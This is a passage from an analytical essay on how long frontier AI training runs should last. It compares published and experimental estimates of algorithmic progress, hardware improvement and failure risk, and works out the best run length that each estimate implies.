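Gabrieli's other main objection is to the assumption that hardware improves smoothly. New AI chips come out every one to two years, and most runs are short enough to fit between two releases, so a developer who delays by a month will usually get the same chips. Sevilla and colleagues had already written in a footnote that progress in steps would leave their main conclusions roughly intact and only occasionally change the best run length by a few months. Epoch AI repeated this view in 2025.

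Between releases, only algorithms improve, and the best length is 1/g_S, or 10.9 months. A release can then change the plan abruptly. In Epoch AI's data on chip sales, Nvidia's GB200 first appears in the last quarter of 2024, with 1.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100. Suppose a developer knows that such a chip is coming:

- If it comes out at least 10.9 months before the deadline, the developer should buy it and train for 10.9 months.
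- If it comes out between 2.7 and 10.9 months before the deadline, the developer should wait and start on the day of release.
- If it comes out later than that, the developer should ignore it and train for 10.9 months on the old chips.

So the best length can be anything from 2.7 to 10.9 months, depending on when the new hardware is released. Gabrieli is right that the smooth formula describes this choice badly, and the shift can be larger than "a few months" suggests. But the model still holds as an upper limit, because with algorithms improving threefold a year, hardware that improves in steps never justifies a run longer than 10.9 months.

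Real releases are less abrupt, since few developers can buy all the chips they want on the first day. In the GB200's first quarter, buyers spent $7.7 billion on it and $19.6 billion on the older H100 and H200. A quarter later they spent $19.8 billion on the GB200 and $8.7 billion on the older chips.

### Uncertain progress and failed runs

Progress in algorithms is at least as hard to predict. Sevilla and colleagues don't model this uncertainty, but they borrow the idea from portfolio theory that an investor who is unsure about the future should avoid locking up money for long. They conclude that uncertainty favours shorter runs and that their estimates of the limit are probably too high.

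The effect seems to be small. Suppose the true best length is equally likely to be 6.1 or 14.2 months, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval. A run of about 8.4 months then keeps, on average, the largest share of the effective compute that the true best length would give. That is shorter than the midpoint of 10.2 months, as expected, but very close to the estimate that ignores uncertainty.

Surprises can also lengthen a run that has already begun. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told Gabrieli that researchers can't predict progress well enough to plan around it, and that they may lose time by switching to an unexpected new method during training. They also claimed that GPT-4 took longer to train because OpenAI changed hardware midway.

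Sevilla and colleagues also give breakdowns as a reason for shorter runs. When Meta trained its OPT language model on 128 servers, the team could not go more than a day or two without something failing, according to its logbook. But breakdowns don't change the best length if they waste the same share of time in every run, because they then lower every run's result by the same proportion.

A risk of losing the whole run shortens the best training length, because the risk grows with every month of training. If that risk is λ per year, the best length becomes 1/(g + λ), just as if progress were faster. An 18% chance of total loss over a year (λ = 0.2) shortens the best run from 8.6 months to 7.5. Checkpoints protect against most hardware failures, so the danger comes mainly from mistakes that make all the earlier work useless, like the bug that forced Hugging Face to restart SmolLM3.

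### Early release instead of a fixed deadline

The model assumes that the developer wants the best result by a certain date and gains nothing by finishing sooner. Sevilla and colleagues raise the objection that researchers are often happy to wait longer for a result. They answer with the competitive argument already described, that badly timed runs will be outclassed. They could also have answered that a patient developer should start later rather than train longer, because the best length for a run doesn't depend on the deadline.

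The more realistic worry is that developers may be more impatient than the model assumes, but Gabrieli argues that this would only make runs shorter. The model could then still give a plausible upper bound on run length, even if its assumptions about developers' motives are inaccurate.

The formula supports this. After L years of training, one more day raises effective compute by one day's share of L. Postponing the entire run by a day would have raised it at the rate g. Once a run is longer than 1/g, further training is the slower of the two ways to improve the model. A developer who thinks the extra training is worth the delay should have accepted the same delay at the start, in exchange for better methods and chips. One who was too impatient to wait at the start should stop before 1/g. (This assumes that a day's delay costs the same whenever it happens.)

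A later commenter under Gabrieli's post, writing from Epoch AI's side, concedes much of the point about developers' motives. As the commenter understands it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The commenter still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

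## How fast algorithms improve: estimates from published models

Algorithmic progress makes up most of the growth rate that determines the best run length, and it is the least certain part. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the release dates, measured capabilities and estimated training compute of released models. Their estimates range from less than twofold a year, which would make the best run length about 14 months, to about 60-fold, which would make it less than three months.

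### Two ways to get a rate from old models

The simpler method picks a level of capability and tracks the least training compute needed to reach it over time. In Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet comparison, the target was to have the correct label among a model's top five guesses for 79.1% of pictures. GoogLeNet (2014) reached it with 4.3 times less training compute than AlexNet, MobileNet (2017) with 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet (2017 and 2018) with 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) with 44 times less. On a logarithmic scale, these records lie roughly on a straight line, and its slope is the rate of progress.

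This count depends on choices that have little to do with progress. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the total reduction in training compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold reduction in three years, or about fourfold a year, compared with 1.7-fold a year for image classifiers.

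The other method fits an equation to many models at once. Suppose three models from 2024 share a recipe and differ only in compute. With 1, 10 and 100 units they score 40, 50 and 60 points on some test, so ten times the compute buys 10 points. A year later, a new model scores 55 with 10 units. The old recipe would have needed about 32 units for that score, so the new methods save a factor of 3.2. In general, if

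score = k × log₁₀(compute) + b × years + constant,

then the yearly multiplier for algorithms is 10^(b/k). Here k is 10 and b is 5.

Dividing by k causes many of the problems with these estimates. If ten times the compute had added only 5 points, the same five-point improvement would have counted as tenfold progress instead of 3.2-fold. Researchers who disagree about how much compute improves performance will therefore disagree about how much algorithms have improved, even if they look at the same new models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the approach to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that extra inputs don't explain. Any errors in the compute estimates also end up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

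### The usual figure of three times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study behind the usual figure for language models, fitted such an equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. It measured capability by how well each model predicts the next token in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The prediction error, called the loss, falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). The study assumed that algorithmic progress acts as if both numbers were growing:

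loss = A / (N e^(pt))^α + B / (D e^(qt))^β

Here t is time in years, and p and q are the rates at which progress makes each parameter and each token more useful. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate p + q. In the preferred version of the model, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Algorithmic progress therefore multiplies effective compute by 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

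The interval is much wider if it also includes uncertainty about which equation is right. Ho and his coauthors tried around 90 versions. The ten that best predicted held-out models gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is equivalent to 256-fold to 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI now gives the study's range as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, calculated from updated data.

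The study also warns against extending its trend over many years. The trend implies a 22,000-fold saving from 2014 to 2023, but the data don't show a saving of even 10,000-fold. The study credits one invention, the transformer architecture that nearly all language models now use, with a sevenfold saving, or almost two years' worth of progress.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the estimate as an input, along with a similar statistical estimate for image classifiers by Erdil and Besiroglu. They estimate that the compute needed halves every 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's line gave 16 months for the same kind of task, so the choice of method alone can change the yearly multiplier from 1.7 to 2.5.

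### Estimates with newer models

Predicting Wikipedia text is quite different from what people now want models to do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a more practical measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

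Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Doubling the compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%. At that rate, the growth in time horizons corresponds to effective compute growing about 14-fold a year. If actual compute grew about fourfold a year, better methods must account for the remaining factor of 3.5. Whitfill and colleagues' own calculation, which uses compute estimates for the models METR tested, also gives 3.5, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. They advise caution because the 37% figure comes from only two model families.

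Ho also led a second study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), with coauthors at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100%, so the team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Multiplying compute by e (2.72) raised capability by 0.168 units on average. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, capability at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly multiplier is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

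That result depends heavily on which Llama generation supplies k. Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the intervals for the three generations together stretch from 1 to 50. Other approaches to the same data gave other answers:

- Fitting compute and date together across all models gives 20, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40.
- Following the cheapest models within narrow bands of capability gives anything from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.
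- Estimating k from all models, instead of within families, gives 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which models define the frontier.

Ho and colleagues expect the last approach to underestimate algorithmic progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the benefit of better methods is counted in k.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least training compute. The median line gives 16-fold progress a year, and a weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, gives about 60-fold. Scher expected 20-fold progress over the following year,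 with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Some of the lines are hard to believe. Epoch AI points out that one of them implies 30,000-fold progress a year.

A study from MIT covers far more models, but its estimates are no more stable. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effects of compute, of methods shared across the field and of each developer's own methods. Shared progress was 7.5-fold between the first period of their data, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which starts in July 2024. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

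Their regression table gives reasons not to rely on that figure. The whole gain appears between the first and middle periods. The result also depends on which models are included. For the 61 largest models from major developers, the coefficients imply a 51-fold gain over the same span, but for the 61 smallest they imply only a 1.7-fold gain. Much of the gap again comes from k, because the estimated benefit of extra compute is less than half as large in the regression for the large models.

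Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year comes from a February 2026 essay in which Ho weighed most of this evidence and called it "pretty shoddy". One of his checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The later model does far better on MMLU, an older version of the test that Mertens and colleagues used. The comparison suggests 2-fold to 5-fold progress a year.

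No better estimate seems to have appeared since. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its work on the subject with entries up to September 2026, includes no later estimate of the overall rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on AI governance, simply quotes a range of 3 to 60.

| Source | Models | Method | Yearly multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Cheapest models | 1.7 | None given |
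| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | Fitted equation | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Models tested by METR, to 2025 | Fitted equation | 3.5 | 1.9–37 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, 2022–2025 | Fitted equation | About 3.5 (converted) | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | Models on 38 benchmarks | Fitted equation | 6 | 1–50 (across Llama families) |
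| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Cheapest models | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted) | 2–200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |
| Epoch AI | Several studies | Ho's judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

### What could be wrong with the estimates

Leading developers seldom publish their training compute. Mertens and colleagues took the sizes of several large proprietary models from a website that estimates them, though their main findings hold without those models. Errors in compute estimates distort the line method more because they don't average out. Underestimating a model's compute may make that model the new record and pull the line down, whereas overestimating it usually just drops the model from the line.

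Wasteful models also distort the line. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. The two companies more likely used their compute differently, since a fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the fitted equations can give biased estimates because they treat methods as equally good everywhere at a given date. If the laboratory with the best methods also has the most chips, its models do well for both reasons, but a fit that doesn't account for the methods will attribute the whole advantage to compute. The estimate of k will then be too large and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. If laboratories with few chips compensate with better methods, the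 errors go the other way.

In Whitfill's simulations, the estimate could be up to four times too high or too low. Ho accepts the criticism of his 2024 study and says the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate. Progress would then be about 12% a year, and the best run length would be nearly two and a half years if chips improve 1.35-fold a year. That is an extreme case, and it fits badly with the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. But differences between laboratories are large. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models are at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth.

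Benchmarks also bias the estimates, because developers can train for the tests that everyone reports. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories publicise with ones they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. At their value of k, 0.12 units is equivalent to a factor of two in compute. If the whole gap had opened in one year, correcting for it would cut the estimate of that year's progress from sixfold to threefold, but if it had opened over several years, it would matter much less.

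The largest gap in the data is post-training compute, which few developers disclose. Most estimates therefore count only pre-training compute, while the benchmark scores reflect both pre-training and post-training. This makes recent models look more efficient than they are, especially reasoning models, which also use extra compute each time they answer. The gains from post-training may still be large. Epoch AI puts the benefit of early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic has informally estimated a threefold gain per year from post-training, but did not explain its reasoning.

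Some of the disagreement is about what the measured progress consists of. In the blog post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of it is better training data, which developers can change mid-run. Some of the progress may also depend on scale. Controlled experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found much smaller gains in small models than the usual trend implies.

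### Catching up and moving ahead

Most of these studies estimate catch-up progress, which is how quickly the cost of an existing capability falls. This is the right measure for a government worried about who will soon be able to train a dangerous model cheaply. A developer planning a frontier run worries about a rival that starts later with the same budget, so it needs to know how much more capability newer methods would get from that budget.

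Catch-up progress probably overstates this, mainly because of distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. But training it required a finished BERT. In the example, B trains before A is finished, so its developer can't train it on A's outputs. An estimate that counts distilled copies made after A's release therefore includes savings that B could not have used to beat A.

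In the data from Mertens and colleagues, shared methods improved 7.5-fold, but the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. The model with the lowest compute figure in the 50-fold comparison was Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the larger model's outputs, and the compute figure appears to cover only the retraining.

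Falling prices are an even worse guide to algorithmic progress. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of using a model of fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and distillation all contribute to the fall.

Hernandez and Brown argued instead that their estimate understates progress. It starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the earlier advances that made AlexNet possible. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute. If progress is fastest just before a capability first appears, catch-up estimates miss the most important part of it.

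This is a good objection to their own 1.7-fold figure. It applies less to the newer estimates that track the most capable models of each period, because a breakthrough at the frontier would raise those estimates too. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5 this way, and Ho and colleagues estimated 6. Both are well below the 16 to 60 that MIRI found for catch-up.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This share mostly reflects how fast compute grew. The best model in their last period had nearly 5,000 times the training compute of the best in their first, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from methods. When two developers have the same budget, neither has such an advantage in compute, so better methods are most of what one can gain by starting later.

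There is some evidence that this gain is uneven. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the highest scores that models reach at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still described later ones well, while in mathematics the limit kept rising. On some tasks, then, a later start with equal compute may gain less than the overall rates suggest. (Benchmarks with little room left for improvement would also produce this pattern.)

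Post-training gives another reason to prefer the lower figures. It comes last, so a developer that spent ten months on pre-training can still use the newest post-training methods. Improvements in those methods therefore help early and late starters about equally. Ho's 10-fold guess rightly includes them because it covers all training, but they are a weak reason to delay a long pre-training run. This would change if post-training itself began to take many months.

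For a frontier run, it seems most reasonable to plan on algorithms improving 3-fold to 6-fold a year, although the data can't rule out 2-fold or 10-fold. At 3-fold to 6-fold, and with chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the best run length is between 5.7 and 8.6 months.

Higher rates shorten the best run length less than proportionally, because the formula uses the logarithm of the multiplier. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 60, a 20-fold increase, only cuts the best length to about a third. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for badly timed runs to a developer who trains for six months regardless of these estimates.

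| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth rate including chips | Best run length | Share of the best effective compute that a six-month run achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.99 | 12.1 months | 82% |
| 3-fold | 1.40 | 8.6 months | 94% |
| 6-fold | 2.09 | 5.7 months | Over 99% |
| 10-fold | 2.60 | 4.6 months | 96% |
| 20-fold | 3.30 | 3.6 months | 86% |
| 60-fold | 4.39 | 2.7 months | 66% |

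## How fast algorithms improve: controlled experiments

Researchers who study published models must separate the effects of methods, data and compute after the fact. An experimenter can instead train the same small model with an old method and a new one, keep everything else fixed, and compare how much compute each needs. Few people have done this across several years of progress. Most of their results show efficiency improving between 1.6-fold and 2.2-fold a year, well below the 3-fold to 6-fold that published models suggest. The experiments suggest that the gap exists partly because a few large changes account for most of the improvement and save more compute as runs get bigger.

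### Swapping one part at a time

In an ablation, the experimenter takes a modern model, puts back the older version of one component, retrains, and measures how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. If the modern model reaches that loss with 1 unit of compute and the altered one needs 1.44, the newer component has an efficiency gain of 1.44.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for every version and compared versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. The gains were small:

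- Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position, saved a factor of 1.44.
- SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer, saved 1.17.
- Rescaling the numbers before each step of the network instead of after it saved 1.87.
- AdamW, the usual procedure for adjusting parameters, saved 1.67 over plain gradient descent.
- Newer schedules for the learning rate saved less than 5%.

Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that people who propose a method tend to report larger gains from it than people who test it later.

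If these gains were independent, they would multiply. To test this, the team built a "Retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the gains from the separate ablations gives a 3.55-fold difference from the modern transformer, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. The team then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

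Their explanation is that old parts work well with other old parts. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so replacing parts one at a time makes each new part look more important than it is. The exact numbers also depend on the method. Comparing individual training runs, instead of lines fitted through many runs, gives 2.7 for the four components and 5.9 for the whole step from LSTM to modern transformer. Either way, multiplying the gains from many papers will overstate progress.

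### Gains that grow with compute

A combined gain of 7.9-fold is far smaller than the 22,000-fold saving that the usual trend implies. Most of the remaining progress seems to appear only in larger models.

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in the passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, with the largest transformer having 29 million parameters. To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed about 10¹⁵ FLOP and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. To reach a lower loss of 4.4, the transformer needed about 30 times more compute than before, and the LSTM needed roughly 25 times as much as the transformer.

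The fitted curves show why. Some of the loss, about 1.9 on this data, is out of reach for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. Above that floor, with C for training compute,

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so it more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The Retro transformer's exponent is 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's 0.093, so the four newer components save about as much in a large run as in a small one.

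This creates a problem for the idea of a yearly rate. Suppose a developer switched to modern transformers once, never changed the method again, and used about four times as much compute each year. The developer's efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but wouldn't rise at all relative to ordinary transformers.

The second comparison is the right one for deciding whether to delay a run. The run would use a transformer whether it started today or next year, so the transformer's growing lead over a network nobody would now choose is no reason to wait. To the extent that studies of published models count this lead as yearly progress, they make waiting look more attractive than it is.

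### A mistake that became expensive

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting an error about how to divide compute between model size and training data. With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Compute-optimal scaling is the split that gives the best result. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much data as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and that it did better with the same compute.

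*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a formula for how much compute the older advice wasted. Putting in different sizes of run gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 7 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

Kaplan and colleagues' advice was almost exactly right at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so testing at that size could not have revealed the mistake. Later researchers traced the mistake to small test models, a failure to count some of the parameters, and a fixed-length warm-up period.

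### Eleven years of gains, added up

Gundlach and colleagues combined their experiments with results from other papers to reconstruct progress from 2012 to 2023. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023, they get a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | About 340 |
| Compute-optimal scaling | 3.7 |
| Mixture-of-experts (from other studies) | 2 |
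| Four newer transformer components | 1.33 |

The factor of 340 is the total divided by the other three factors. A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only some parts of the network for each token. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and compute-optimal scaling account for 88% of the gain. A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years averages about 2.1-fold a year.

An earlier version of the paper put that total at 6,930 for the same period and 21,400 at 2025 levels of compute. In the current version's sensitivity test, changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year.

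The LSTM experiments stop short of 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 3,360 figure depends on extending a line by five orders of magnitude. Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, calls this "heroically extrapolating". Better settings might also narrow the gap, because nobody has spent years tuning LSTMs for large runs the way thousands of people have tuned transformers.

The reconstruction may also understate scale-dependence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models that found much more than a twofold gain. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are incompatible, but both studies find that the gain keeps growing with compute.

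Holding compute constant shows how much of the measured progress came from growth in compute. With the earlier version's figures, the total gain for a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP is only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the switch from LSTM to transformer. Gundlach spreads this gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58-fold a year. Forethought spreads it over 2017 to 2025 and gets 1.9-fold a year, or a doubling every 13 months. The yearly average depends heavily on the years chosen because most of the progress came from one event.

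### Training GPT-2 again, faster

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a separate check. Contestants race to train a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on a fixed body of text, all using eight H100 chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. It then hardly changed until July, and fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months.

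The 15-fold improvement in 2024 includes progress from earlier years, because contestants started from something close to the 2019 recipe and began by applying five years of other people's ideas. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) therefore spreads the whole improvement, roughly 30-fold, over the seven years from 2019, which gives about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size. Gundlach also estimated the number of operations behind each record and found that nearly all the saved time came from doing fewer operations. Running the same operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

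The speedrun's rules exclude better data, so Gundlach estimated the gain from better data using attempts to reproduce GPT-2. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 Small on the equivalent of 100 billion tokens. Andrej Karpathy, whose code the speedrun started from, used fewer than 10 billion tokens to match that model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a short passage. Counting this as another 10-fold gain raises the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

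This second figure is much less certain. OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its data, and part of the gain comes from knowing to repeat text less often rather than from better text. The newer data, a set of educational web pages, may also just suit HellaSwag.

Even the 1.6 figure could be too high or too low. Contestants tune their methods to this one task, and the speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the tricks to fail in larger models. But a contest at a fixed small size can't detect gains that appear only at scale. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold improvement, while the ablation study predicts 2.85-fold. Gundlach thinks problems with the speedrun and innovations missing from his earlier study both contribute to the difference.

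In 2019, OpenAI spent a week and about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. In January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat project beat that model's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy put the reduction in cost at 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Within another week, the training time on nanochat's leaderboard fell from 3.04 hours to 2.76.

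But this is a fall in cost rather than in compute. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better chips and faster software as well as better methods. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a rough split in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which he describes as plausible but not measured: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from the learning algorithm and 8-fold from data. If it is about right, algorithms and data together account for a 40-fold saving, or 1.7-fold a year.

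### Better recipes or better text

The largest experiment on data is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026. It used seven published training recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to the open model OLMo 2's, and seven public text datasets from the same years. It trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

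Multiplying those gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but the measured improvement from the oldest pair to the newest was 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. The study describes the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the differences in benchmark scores. When measured in compute, however, the gains overlap, much as those from the transformer's components did.

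Better data may also matter less at larger scales. Bad text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity, while a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helped small runs but hurt large ones. Small experiments understate the value of better recipes, however, because many recipe improvements keep very large runs stable or let them fit in memory, which helps little in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

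### Byrnes's case against fast exponentials

Based on this kind of evidence, Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He multiplies gains of roughly threefold from mixture-of-experts, 1.5-fold from the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and twofold from everything they left out.

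Byrnes had started from a lower estimate of 3-fold to 5-fold. One commenter objected that the ablations covered only six innovations, and listed 15 others that recent Chinese models use, including a new optimiser, Muon, which the commenter estimated gave a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach replied that his study stopped in mid-2023 and that most of those methods came later. Byrnes raised his estimate, which excludes data, longer context windows, hardware-specific tuning, and changes such as reasoning that he thinks a single efficiency number describes badly.

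He attributes the eight-month halving time in the 2024 statistical study to the scale effect described above, in which one-time changes look like continuous progress because compute keeps growing. One commenter doubted this because the study's data include many models of different sizes from the same years. In principle, that should allow the study to separate progress over time from growth in compute, although the two are so closely correlated that the results are noisy.

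Byrnes also disputes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that the efficiency of AI training was improving by "maybe ~4x/year". Amodei described a steady stream of "compute multipliers", mostly of about 1.2, some of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. A fourfold annual improvement would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes allows for slower progress in the past but thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold over that period, which Byrnes finds implausible.

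He suspects double-counting. A company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buy more chips, and see that share fall to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold gain, even though the company is only as efficient as it was before it bought the chips. Multiplying that gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice. A commenter collected figures that fit this account. Large training runs reached between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed from 2019 to 2025, with no strong upward trend.

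Commenters pointed out that Amodei's figure was for "today", so progress may have been slower before. Byrnes doubts that it has sped up much, since the easiest improvements should have come first. A simpler possibility is that Amodei's figure of 4 includes hardware, since just before giving it he remarked that an older estimate of 1.68-fold left hardware out. If so, it nearly matches the 4.05 that Epoch AI uses for chips and algorithms combined, and gives a best run length of 8.7 months.

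Ho agrees with part of this. In the same essay for Epoch AI, he points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the later model's methods a million times as efficient. Their architectures don't look different enough for that. He accepts that much of the measured progress comes from better data and a handful of scale-dependent changes, but he doesn't think either explanation fully accounts for it. Scale-dependent gains can't explain why models improved considerably in the year before he wrote, when training compute didn't grow much. He still guesses that progress is tenfold a year.

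Ho's tenfold estimate includes post-training, while the experiments cover only pre-training on public text, so the two disagree less than they appear to. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to total progress, but a better guide to what a developer loses by starting a long pre-training run early. They also leave out proprietary and synthetic data, and they can't rule out larger gains at frontier scale.

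### How unevenly runs age

Taken as steady rates, with chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the experimental results allow longer runs than the 8.6 months of the 2025 update:

| Evidence | What it counts | Yearly multiplier | Best run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 2023 compute | Architecture and scaling, including the transformer | 2.1 | 11.6 months |
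| NanoGPT speedrun (Gundlach) | Methods at fixed data and size | 1.6 | 15.6 months |
| Speedrun plus data (Gundlach) | Methods and data | 2.2 | 11.0 months |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Recipes and data | 1.57 | 16.0 months |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithm, without the two largest changes | 1.3 | 21 months |

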